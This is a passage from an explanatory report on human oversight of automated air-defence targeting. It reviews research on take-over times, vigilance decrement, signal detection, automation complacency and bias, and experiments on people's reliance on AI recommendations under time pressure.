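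*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also finds that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. But it associates urgent warnings with 37% longer take-over times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made drivers faster. The two analyses may define urgency differently. Zhang and colleagues defined it mainly by the time left before a collision, while the other analysis treats the available time as a separate factor. Zhang and colleagues' result is the safer guide to the effect of a short deadline because it is also supported by experiments that varied only the available time.

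Drivers vary widely in how long they take to regain control from an automated vehicle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no single take-over time that holds for all situations. The distribution usually has a long tail, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly but some take much longer. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, reported by EE World Online, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A designer who allowed only the average time would leave many drivers with too little, and a veto window based on the average would likewise be too short for many operators.

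Times from real cars can also differ greatly from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.1 seconds from 1,143 take-overs recorded by four car manufacturers. The drivers were probably test drivers who were watching the road, so their times may be a better guide to how fast an alert, trained operator would react than times from volunteers playing a game on a tablet. Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car.

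### Hands on the controls, but not yet aware

A driver can take over an automated car before understanding the traffic. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* analysed 540 take-overs. Drivers pressed the take-over button after 3.1 seconds on average, and after 5.6 seconds at most. They needed another 3.9 seconds on average to regain control of the car, and 21 seconds in the slowest case.

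Lu and colleagues measured how long people take to build situation awareness. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was going faster or slower than their own. Their knowledge of how many cars there were and where improved with longer scenes, up to 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds, probably because people have to find the cars before they can follow how they move.

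Participants were also poor judges of whether they had seen enough. Those who felt they had too little time did no worse, on average, than those who felt they had plenty. An operator's confidence may therefore be a bad guide to whether the check is complete.

Other studies give similar or longer times. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) report that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which a 3-second warning produced the fastest reactions and a 7-second warning the safest, while awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need 15 seconds to regain control after highly automated driving and up to 40 seconds to steady the car completely. In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle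 Data*, 20 people were ready to drive after 4.5 seconds, but they had a simpler task, which was mainly to avoid the car ahead.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the program fail. People who had relied on it were slower to decide what to do, and the delay was associated with poor situation awareness. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

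In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) studied the division of work between person and computer in a game rather like air defence. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, with ten levels of computer help. The students let the most boxes through when they worked without help. They eliminated the most when they made the decisions and the computer carried them out, and fewer when they and the computer worked out the options together.

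Keeping people partly involved may help them recover faster when automation fails, but this is less certain. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found that few studies had systematically tested the effects of different degrees of automation, and their results were mixed.

### Comparing these times with 8.6 seconds

| What the person does | Average time | Left of 8.6 s |
|---|---|---|
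| Takes back control of a car | 2.7 s | 5.9 s |
| Responds to an automated car's suggestion | up to 3.5 s | at least 5.1 s |
| Decides whether to fire (expert aircrew) | 6.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Learns where the surrounding cars are | 7 to 12 s | 1.6 s or none |
| Judges their relative speeds | 20 s or more | none |

An operator who is already following the track and only has to approve or stop a shot therefore has a good chance of acting in time. An operator who was busy with something else may press the button in time without yet knowing whether the shot is right. Detection at Kopp's longer range would allow 18 seconds. In that time, even a distracted operator could usually learn where everything is, but not always how it relates to flight plans or radio calls.

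Trained crews have advantages over drivers. They sit with the controls in front of them, have rehearsed the responses, and have a screen showing speeds that a driver has to estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a warning responded about half a second sooner, and a crew on high alert would probably also respond sooner. Drivers' times for judging relative speed are therefore a poor guide to how long an operator needs to read a track.

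Driving experiments omit much of what makes an air-defence operator's decision difficult. A driver who is unsure can brake and look again, but an operator cannot undo the damage after an interceptor has hit an airliner. A driver can usually see the obstacle, whereas an operator sees only a track and may need information from someone else to identify it. Rushing can also reduce accuracy, and a crew short of sleep may respond more slowly than rested volunteers.

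Most take-over experiments also measure time from a clear warning or a visible hazard. A crew gets no such warning when the computer has misclassified a friendly aircraft, so some of the 8.6 seconds will pass before anyone has a reason to doubt what the screen shows.

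## How long can people keep watch for something that almost never happens?

The 8.6 seconds left for a human check are of little use unless someone notices the track when it appears, and an air defence crew may go months without an attack. Psychologists call watching for such rare events vigilance and have studied it since the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay, using radar to search for German submarines, which appeared on the screen as small blips. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, reports that the radar observers missed blips more often the longer they were on watch, even though they were extensively trained and motivated. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

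Mackworth reduced the job to watching a pointer on a blank white face. The pointer moved round like a clock hand, one step each second, but occasionally skipped a step, and participants had to report every skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred steps.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Participants who rested for 30 minutes after the first half-hour recovered completely. Those who also had to listen for a telephone while watching did worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder.

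Another version of the test resembled an air defence alert. A second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told participants to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. The warning made no difference to their performance. Raising a crew's alert level may therefore improve its attention less than commanders hope, although the participants had no real attack to fear.

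### How much people lose, and how soon

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies in which people watched for simple visual signals. On average, their detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points, with half of the drop in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Someone who detected 95% of signals at first would end up detecting about 85%, and miss three times as many. Because the decline happens so early, an operator two hours into a watch probably performs little worse than one at 40 minutes, tiredness aside.

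The ten-point figure is rough. Few of the studies had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so Teichner used the best score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. A lucky early score would exaggerate the later fall. About as many studies found losses below ten points as above.

Losses were much larger when people had to follow a moving object, especially a sweeping clock hand that paused for a fraction of a second. Longer pauses were easier to catch, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection improves as signals lengthen, up to about four seconds. In 1971 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that people show no decline in detecting signals that stay in view, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's 2025 review of 75 years of research.

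An air defence track normally stays on the screen, so an inattentive operator is more likely to notice it late than to miss it. With a Mach 3 missile, a delay of a few seconds could have the same result as missing it. Early experiments found that people respond more slowly as a watch goes on, and a 1966 review concluded that slower responses and missed signals reflect the same underlying change.

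People differ widely in how their vigilance changes over time. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that a steep fall followed by a plateau describes individuals poorly, even though it fits groups well, and that some studies find no decline. A commander therefore cannot use the average curve to predict when a particular operator's vigilance will decline.

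### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher can miss a signal because they can't distinguish it from the background, or because they notice something but decide the evidence is too weak to report. Signal detection theory separates these causes by measuring both the hit rate, which is the share of real signals the watcher reports, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events the watcher reports as signals.

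The theory uses the same two overlapping bell curves as the earlier example of a crew deciding when to fire. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%. In the firing example, d′ was 2, and moving the threshold from 1 to 2 raised c from 0 to 1.

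Now suppose that an operator's hits fall from 90% to 75% during a watch, and false alarms fall from 5% to 2%.

| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 75% |
| False alarms | 5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Criterion, c | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Sensitivity, the operator's ability to tell signals from background, barely changes. The criterion rises a great deal, meaning the operator has become more reluctant to report signals. The change in sensitivity alone would have reduced hits to 88%, and the change in criterion alone would have reduced them to 78%.

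In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman tested when people lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from other sounds. Some participants listened for a tone hidden in bursts of noise. Others listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones, which they could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Over 45 minutes everyone became less willing to report a signal, but sensitivity fell only among people who had to rely on memory and heard 30 sounds a minute.

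Later work found that the loss of sensitivity was more widespread. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. The average effect size was 0.73, so the average fall was about three quarters as large as the ordinary scatter in the scores.

When the screen is quiet, the main problem is likely to be that operators grow more reluctant to report a threat. In crowded airspace, where tracks change often and operators must compare each one with their memory of how airliners behave, their ability to tell threats from airliners may also decline.

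### Why rare signals are harder to catch

In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, volunteers searched a row of six discs every two seconds for one slightly larger than the others. The proportion of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which indicates that they required stronger evidence before reporting one. They became stricter as the session went on, especially when larger discs were rare, but their ability to tell the discs apart held steady.

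This reluctance can be rational. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion:

best β = [P(no signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here P means probability, and β is another way to express the criterion. The watcher should report a signal only when the evidence is at least β times as likely with a signal present as without one.

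Suppose that one track in 1,000 is an attacker and that a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad. The best β is then 999. With a d′ of 2, an operator who followed the formula would detect fewer than one attack in a hundred. If a missed attack is instead 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to about 10, and the operator detects 44% of attacks and reports 1.6% of harmless tracks. These figures are invented, but as attacks become rarer, an operator always needs stronger evidence to justify a report, unless missed attacks are given more weight.

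Watchers seem to learn during a session how rare the signals are. In 1978 Craig examined 30 published studies and found that people tend to start by reporting more signals than occur, then reduce their reports towards the true number. Gawron describes how this could become a vicious circle, in which a cautious watcher reports fewer signals, takes the small number of reports as a sign that signals are rare, and becomes more cautious still.

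Instructors often show trainees many signals in a short time, which may lead them to expect signals too often on watch. Gawron reports that newly trained operators' performance declined less on watch if signals had also been rare in training. Yet *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained on frequent signals later did better than people trained on rare ones. Both findings could hold if training on frequent signals improves detection overall but also makes it decline more during a watch. The difference between training and real watches is extreme for Patriot crews, whose certification exercises are full of simulated battles.

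Expectations also affect where people look. Watchers favour the parts of a display where signals are most likely, so an attack from an unusual direction may get less attention.

### Why performance falls

According to resource theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues had 64 students inspect images of electronic parts for 50 minutes. A new image appeared every three seconds, and one part in twenty was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part, while the others pressed it for each good part, a routine that should encourage them to respond without thinking.

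Detections fell in both groups. Students rated the two tasks as about equally demanding and stressful, and much more so than a simple card-sorting task. This is good evidence that an uneventful watch is not restful, but it supports resource theory only indirectly, because a task can feel exhausting even if no mental resource has run out. Only 16 students in each group rated the workload, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the tasks.

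According to underload theories, attention lapses instead because people with too little to do get bored and start thinking about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment by Ariga and Lleras in which people performed better on an undemanding watch when they also had a second task. If watching drained a fixed supply of capacity, the second task should have made their performance worse. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study in which participants reported more thoughts unrelated to the task as the watch went on.

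Both theories could be partly right if people watch best with a moderate amount to do. In one recent experiment, vigilance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not at an intermediate level, although later work has not always reproduced this.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that a shifting criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Many watchers raise almost no false alarms to begin with. If they become more reluctant to report a signal, their hits fall but their false alarms have little room to fall, so the calculated d′, the measure of sensitivity, drops even though they can distinguish signals as well as before.

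To test this, they asked people to report words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they added words for other creatures, which people might be tempted to report by mistake. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every response. When they counted only responses to the targets and the tempting words, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but people still adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a word. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument the following year. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that the argument leaves out large parts of the literature, and think it is unjustified to reject sensitivity loss in all vigilance tasks.

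A watcher's attention may also lapse for a moment, causing them to miss even a clear signal. McCarley and Yamani (2021) looked for such lapses by comparing how people responded to signals of different strengths early and late in a watch. A stricter criterion mainly makes people miss faint signals, whereas lapses make them miss strong ones too. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lapses, a stricter criterion and reduced sensitivity. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a much larger dataset, they found evidence of lapses but not of reduced sensitivity.

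Neither of the two 2025 reviews settles on a single cause. Klein and Feltmate think several causes operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks. They want researchers to repeat the older comparisons of tasks using methods that avoid false signs of sensitivity loss. The evidence for a stricter criterion and for lapses is currently stronger than the evidence for sensitivity loss. Lapses are particularly dangerous in air defence because an inattentive operator can overlook an obvious missile as easily as an ambiguous track.

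### Soldiers at a simulated console

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, tested 22 US soldiers, none of them drone operators, in a four-hour simulated drone mission. The soldiers watched a map of friendly and enemy symbols, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy appeared. Events came four times a minute for two hours and 19 times a minute for the other two, with a 15-minute break between the two periods.

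In the quiet condition, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% for the rest of the two hours. Response times across both conditions rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.21 in the next 15, and began to level off at 1.28 by 45 minutes. The extra quarter of a second would use only 3% of an operator's 8.6 seconds. The fall in accuracy is more serious, because the soldiers' error rate rose from about one event in twelve to one in five.

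In the busy condition, accuracy stayed near 91% during the first session, but it also declined when the soldiers returned for a second session. This is weak evidence that a busier operator watches better. The pandemic had reduced the sample, and the analysis that included both workloads found no significant effect on accuracy. The decline in the quiet condition appeared only when the researchers analysed that condition separately, and its statistical significance was borderline.

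Laboratory studies often find the opposite, with a steeper decline when events come faster. Many of the extra events in these studies are harmless ones that people must inspect but not respond to, so they add work without much variety. Results for complicated displays also conflict. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment with three displays in which performance declined from the first signal. It also cites experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals in which performance hardly declined over several hours. Performance in these latter experiments was steady but not necessarily good, because people still missed many signals.

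A more realistic simulation put soldiers on sentry duty in a foxhole for three hours. They watched for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops, pressed a key when they detected one and fired a simulated rifle. Johnson and McMenemy reported in 1989 that the soldiers took longer to detect targets as time went on and their mood changed from vigour to fatigue.

Even these tasks were far busier than most air defence watches. The soldiers in the drone study's quiet condition dealt with four events a minute, or about 480 in two hours. An air defence crew may see hundreds of harmless tracks in that time and no attack.

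### Do laboratories create the decline?

The psychologist Peter Hancock has called the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, he argues that experimenters cause the decline by making people keep an artificial watch, so it may reflect laboratory design more than attention in ordinary life.

Volunteers in vigilance studies have often had little practice and little at stake. Teichner, who had taken part in such experiments himself, strongly suspected that people became less motivated with each session. If so, some of what researchers measure as failing attention may be a reasonable loss of interest in a pointless task.

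Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines appear in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Animals show them as well. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders' rate of correct detections fell from about 57% to 40% over 12 minutes. The rate for human participants fell from about 80% to 70%. Doubts about the value of the research presumably don't explain the spiders' decline, but the experimenters had imposed the task on them too.

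Even people who watch for a living, and understand what a missed signal would mean, get worse at it over time. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall report from Sharpe's studies that even highly trained lifeguards become significantly worse at detecting drowning within 10 minutes of continuous watching, regardless of experience. The wartime radar observers whose failures prompted Mackworth's work were also professionals on real patrols.

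Accident records are harder to interpret. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation of more than 400 US military drone mishaps, which found that inattention was one of the main contributors. This does not show that attention declined during the shift, since the operators could have been inattentive from the start.

Hancock's objection applies less to air defence than to everyday life. Even if people falter because someone else has made them keep watch, air defence crews are also under orders to keep watch. Crews have company and other duties, which can relieve the monotony but can also draw their eyes away from the screen. A second person does not guarantee that someone is watching either. Gawron cites midair collisions in which both the pilot and the air traffic controller had failed to keep proper watch.

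Experiments cannot yet measure how well people watch for something that happens once a year. Researchers need repeated signals to calculate a detection rate. Volunteers in Mackworth's clock test saw 36 an hour, but a single crew facing one attack a year would take decades to see that many. As signals become rarer, people respond more slowly and need more evidence before they report one, so a real crew may well do worse than the volunteers, but nobody knows by how much.

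## How often do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In most vigilance experiments, volunteers searched for signals unaided, but air defence operators work with a machine that is nearly always right. Working with such a machine affects how hard they look for its mistakes and what they believe.

### Failing to check and failing to doubt

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. If the computer classifies a returning fighter as a missile, a complacent operator does not check the list of friendly flights, while a biased operator has read the list and knows that a fighter is due on that route but accepts the label anyway.

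*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the mistakes that bias produces into errors of commission, such as firing because the computer wrongly recommends it, and errors of omission, such as doing nothing about a threat because the computer raised no alert.

Cowen and Williams treat complacency and bias as two names for one condition, and after an accident it can be hard to establish which was at work. The difference matters for preventing the next mistake, because a complacent operator needs a reason to look, which won't help a biased operator who has already looked.

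Missing a failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who divides attention sensibly among many instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than the task warranted. Most experiments count missed failures, which isn't enough by itself to show this.

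### When the machine is steadily reliable

The concern that automation might make operators complacent began in aviation. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, cites the psychologist Earl Wiener's 1981 warning that pilots could become complacent if they relied too much on automated systems. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), provided the first experimental evidence that this complacency harms performance.

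Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. The share it detected stayed low for some participants, stayed high for others, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

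After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. In a second arrangement, participants only monitored the systems, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

So people can supervise a machine well when that is their only job, but they do badly when they have other work and see no new reason to distrust the machine. Later research on decision aids supports this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Patriot crews face both conditions, since they spend much of the day on routine tasks and their system behaves much the same from week to week.

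The machine in the 1993 experiment failed repeatedly, which a fielded system should not do. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a single failure, which came either early or late in a half-hour session. People doing several tasks at once often missed it, and they missed it more often when it came late. The 1996 experiment is closer to an air defence watch because people had no earlier failures to learn from, although a real watch lasts much longer than half an hour.

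An earlier simulation of air traffic control found no such harm. A computer aid warned participants about aircraft on conflicting courses but occasionally missed a conflict. The researchers expected people with the aid to catch these missed conflicts less efficiently than people working without it, but the results did not support this. This may be because the task consisted mainly of monitoring. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants also did well when monitoring was their only task.

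### Faulty advice about targets

In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman studied the same question in weapons control. In a simulation, eighteen people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One version of the computer aid only organised the information they needed. Three others also suggested decisions, ranging from a list of options to a single recommendation. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

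People were faster with correct help than with none. When the more reliable aid was wrong, people chose less accurately if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. Errors by the less reliable aid, which was right 60% of the time, harmed decisions under both kinds of help. A likely reason for the difference with the more reliable aid is that people given a recommendation can skip comparing the options, while those given only information still have to compare them and may notice the mistake.

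Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in 2004 that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks in which the system seldom fails. In military command, conditions change in ways designers cannot foresee, so a decision aid will never be perfectly reliable, and commanders have little time to notice its mistakes. People under time pressure also tend to stick to one way of solving a problem, even a poor one, and accepting the recommendation is usually the quickest.

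In a longer simulation, 131 psychology students each supervised four drones for two hours. Among other tasks, they checked photographs in which software had marked certain tanks as enemy targets. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in their dimensions and gun length, and students had 20 seconds to confirm or overrule the software's recommendation on whether to strike. The recommendations were right about 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

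In the tank task, students relied on the software less as time passed, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more as they tired. At first they accepted its recommendations more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. The researchers suggest that students saw judging the software as one more job and stopped doing it when they tired. This was a poor way to save effort, at least for the group whose software was right 87% of the time.

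With the poorer software, the students' accuracy in judging the tanks stayed roughly steady for 45 minutes, declined for an hour, then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have encouraged a final effort. An air defence crew on alert has no similar way of knowing when an attack will come.

None of these experiments measured how often trained crews catch their system's errors, and no published study appears to have done so. The students in them had less skill and less reason to care than a Patriot crew. They also got far more practice at catching errors during the test than most crews get in years, because even the better drone software got about one recommendation in eight wrong.

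### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Compliance with a warning system, which means acting on its alerts, is easy to confuse with reliance, which means taking no precautions when there is no alert. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and missed threats give them a reason to rely on the system less.

In 2006 Dixon and Wickens found this pattern in an experiment and reported that the two effects were largely independent. In earlier work by Wickens and colleagues, frequent false alarms made people worse at the task the alarm was supposed to help with. Frequent misses did more harm to their other tasks, because they kept going back to the raw data to look for what the system had missed.

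Researchers have not settled whether false alarms or misses are worse. In 2007 Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms did more damage to the task the system was supporting, as people began to discount its alerts. But Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a marginal trend towards worse performance among controllers when the aid was prone to misses rather than false alarms.

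The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. With an imperfect aid, their performance dropped significantly and they felt more confident about working without it, but their trust ratings did not differ. Asking operators how much they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how they will behave when it errs.

Designers can't accept many misses when each could be a warhead, so they have good reason to set a classifier to report anything doubtful. This loses one benefit of frequent misses, which would keep the crew alert to the raw sensor data. It also leaves the crew to deal with false alarms. Because attacks are rare, these are far more common than one would expect from the classifier's error rate.

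### Why a 99% accurate classifier can be wrong nine times out of ten

Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile and that the classifier errs 1% of the time each way. It mislabels 1% of hostile tracks as harmless and 1% of harmless tracks as hostile. Out of 100,000 tracks:

| | Labelled hostile | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile tracks | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 harmless tracks | 999 | 98,901 |

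The computer applies the label "hostile" to 1,098 tracks, and only 99 of them are hostile, which is 9%. In general:

share of "hostile" labels that are right = (p × h) ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of tracks that are hostile, h is the share of hostile tracks that the classifier labels correctly, and f is the share of harmless tracks that it labels hostile. Because harmless tracks are so common, f matters much more than h. Labelling every hostile track correctly would barely change the 9%, but cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 50%.

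The share of tracks that are hostile, p, can change within minutes. If half of the tracks in view are hostile, as they might be during a raid, 99% of the same classifier's "hostile" labels are right. An operator who has learned on quiet days to disbelieve the label will then be wrong almost every time. An operator trained in exercises full of attacks can make the opposite mistake by believing the label on a quiet day.

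A human check can help a great deal if it adds new evidence. Suppose the operator also misjudges 1% of attackers and 1% of harmless tracks, independently of the computer, and the crew fires only when both judge a track hostile. They would then fire on 98 attackers and about 10 harmless tracks, so 91% of the shots would be right. If the operator catches only half of the harmless tracks that the computer labels hostile, and rejects no real attackers, 17% of the shots would be right. If the operator accepts every label, only 9% would be.

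The calculation holds only if the operator's errors are independent of the computer's. If the computer has the wrong height for an airliner, an operator who reads that height from the screen will probably share its error, however carefully they read. Evidence from outside the system, such as a flight plan, is a better check than rereading the same numbers.

### More automation, fewer errors and worse ones

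Designers could respond to human failings by giving the machine more of the work. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see what happens when designers do this. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more of a given step or takes over later steps, such as choosing what to do instead of only sorting information.

With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together performed better in routine conditions, and people's workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, performance and situation awareness were worse than with less automation. The harm was most likely to appear once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The same boundary mattered in the 2007 targeting experiment. The results of Kaber and Endsley's game also favoured leaving decisions to people.

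Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does. In an invented example, a crew with modest automation decides correctly 90% of the time when the machine works and 80% of the time when it fails. With more automation, the crew is right 98% of the time when the machine works but only 50% of the time when it fails. If all errors are equally bad, the extra automation is better as long as the machine fails in fewer than 21% of cases.

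But an error that follows a machine failure may be far worse than an ordinary one, for example if the machine tends to fail by labelling friendly aircraft as missiles. If such an error is 50 times as bad, the extra automation is better only when the machine fails in fewer than about 0.5% of cases. A test that reports one overall accuracy figure would not show this, because it counts every error equally and may include hardly any machine failures.

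A more reliable machine can make the system safer overall even if it makes people complacent. Suppose a machine errs in 10% of cases and people catch 80% of its errors, so mistakes get through in 2% of cases. If a better machine errs in 1% of cases and people catch only 30% of its errors, mistakes get through in 0.7%. The remaining mistakes will surprise the crew more, though, and the crew will have less practice at recovering from them.

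### Following advice from an AI

Artificial intelligence has widened the range of advice that soldiers receive. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

The largest experiment on such advice, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The 8.6 seconds left for a human check in the Mach 3 missile example happens to fall between these limits.

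In most rounds the participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge expect too much of it, and people with more knowledge have learned its limits.

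Trust in AI was also related to how often people changed their answers, but it tended to rise with background, so the researchers could not fully separate the two. Unexpectedly, when the adviser was described as well tested, people changed their answers most often for a human, but when it was described as still in testing, they did so more often for an AI.

These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, and a changed answer could be either a correction or a mistake. Participants got only about 53% of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 50%, so they had little to lose by taking advice. People who had done better in practice changed their answers less, which makes sense if they had more reason to trust their own judgement.

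In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations and the civilians after 23%. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. The civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

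To measure automation bias itself, the researchers looked at easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The civilians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 9% of these rounds. That percentage is based on all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. It would be considerably higher if it were based only on rounds in which the AI contradicted a right answer.

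The cadets were less prone to such errors. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education may be part of the reason, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly compared with 52% for the matched civilians. That skill could explain much of the difference even if both groups had the same attitude to machines. The cadets also took the test three years later, when people had more experience of AI tools, and far more of them were men.

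The cadets' overall trust score was almost the same as the civilians', and they were more likely to see benefits in AI, so they did not simply dislike it. But slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas among the civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

These experiments probably overstate how often people catch the machine's mistakes, because participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice and so had an answer to defend. On an air defence console, the computer's label is usually there from the start, and an operator may never form a separate opinion.

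### Time pressure, expertise and explanations

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that short deadlines had a subtler effect than making people copy the machine's mistakes more often. It measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

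In the experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it led people to give the AI's advice more weight. So when the advice was wrong, they moved further in the wrong direction and lost more accuracy than time pressure alone would explain. Time pressure markedly reduced their performance without AI help, and the drop was less evident when they had help. Quick AI advice may therefore be most useful under time pressure, which is also when its errors do the most harm. The finding on frequency is less certain because the deadline may not have created realistic stress.

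A missile crew often has to choose between two actions, so an operator cannot move partway towards the advice. If time pressure makes operators give the recommendation more weight, some who would have kept their own answer will change it. The pathology result is therefore only weak evidence that a hurried crew would resist bad advice.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and gained by finishing quickly. The four studies that found no such evidence all tested experts on the kind of work they normally do. Where researchers did find bias among experts doing familiar work, it was much weaker.

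Many of the larger effects may therefore come from people who had little reason to check. Missile crews have good reason to check and know their equipment, but even a crew that is expert at running the console may have almost no experience of its errors, because errors are rare and a correct "harmless" label is not memorable.

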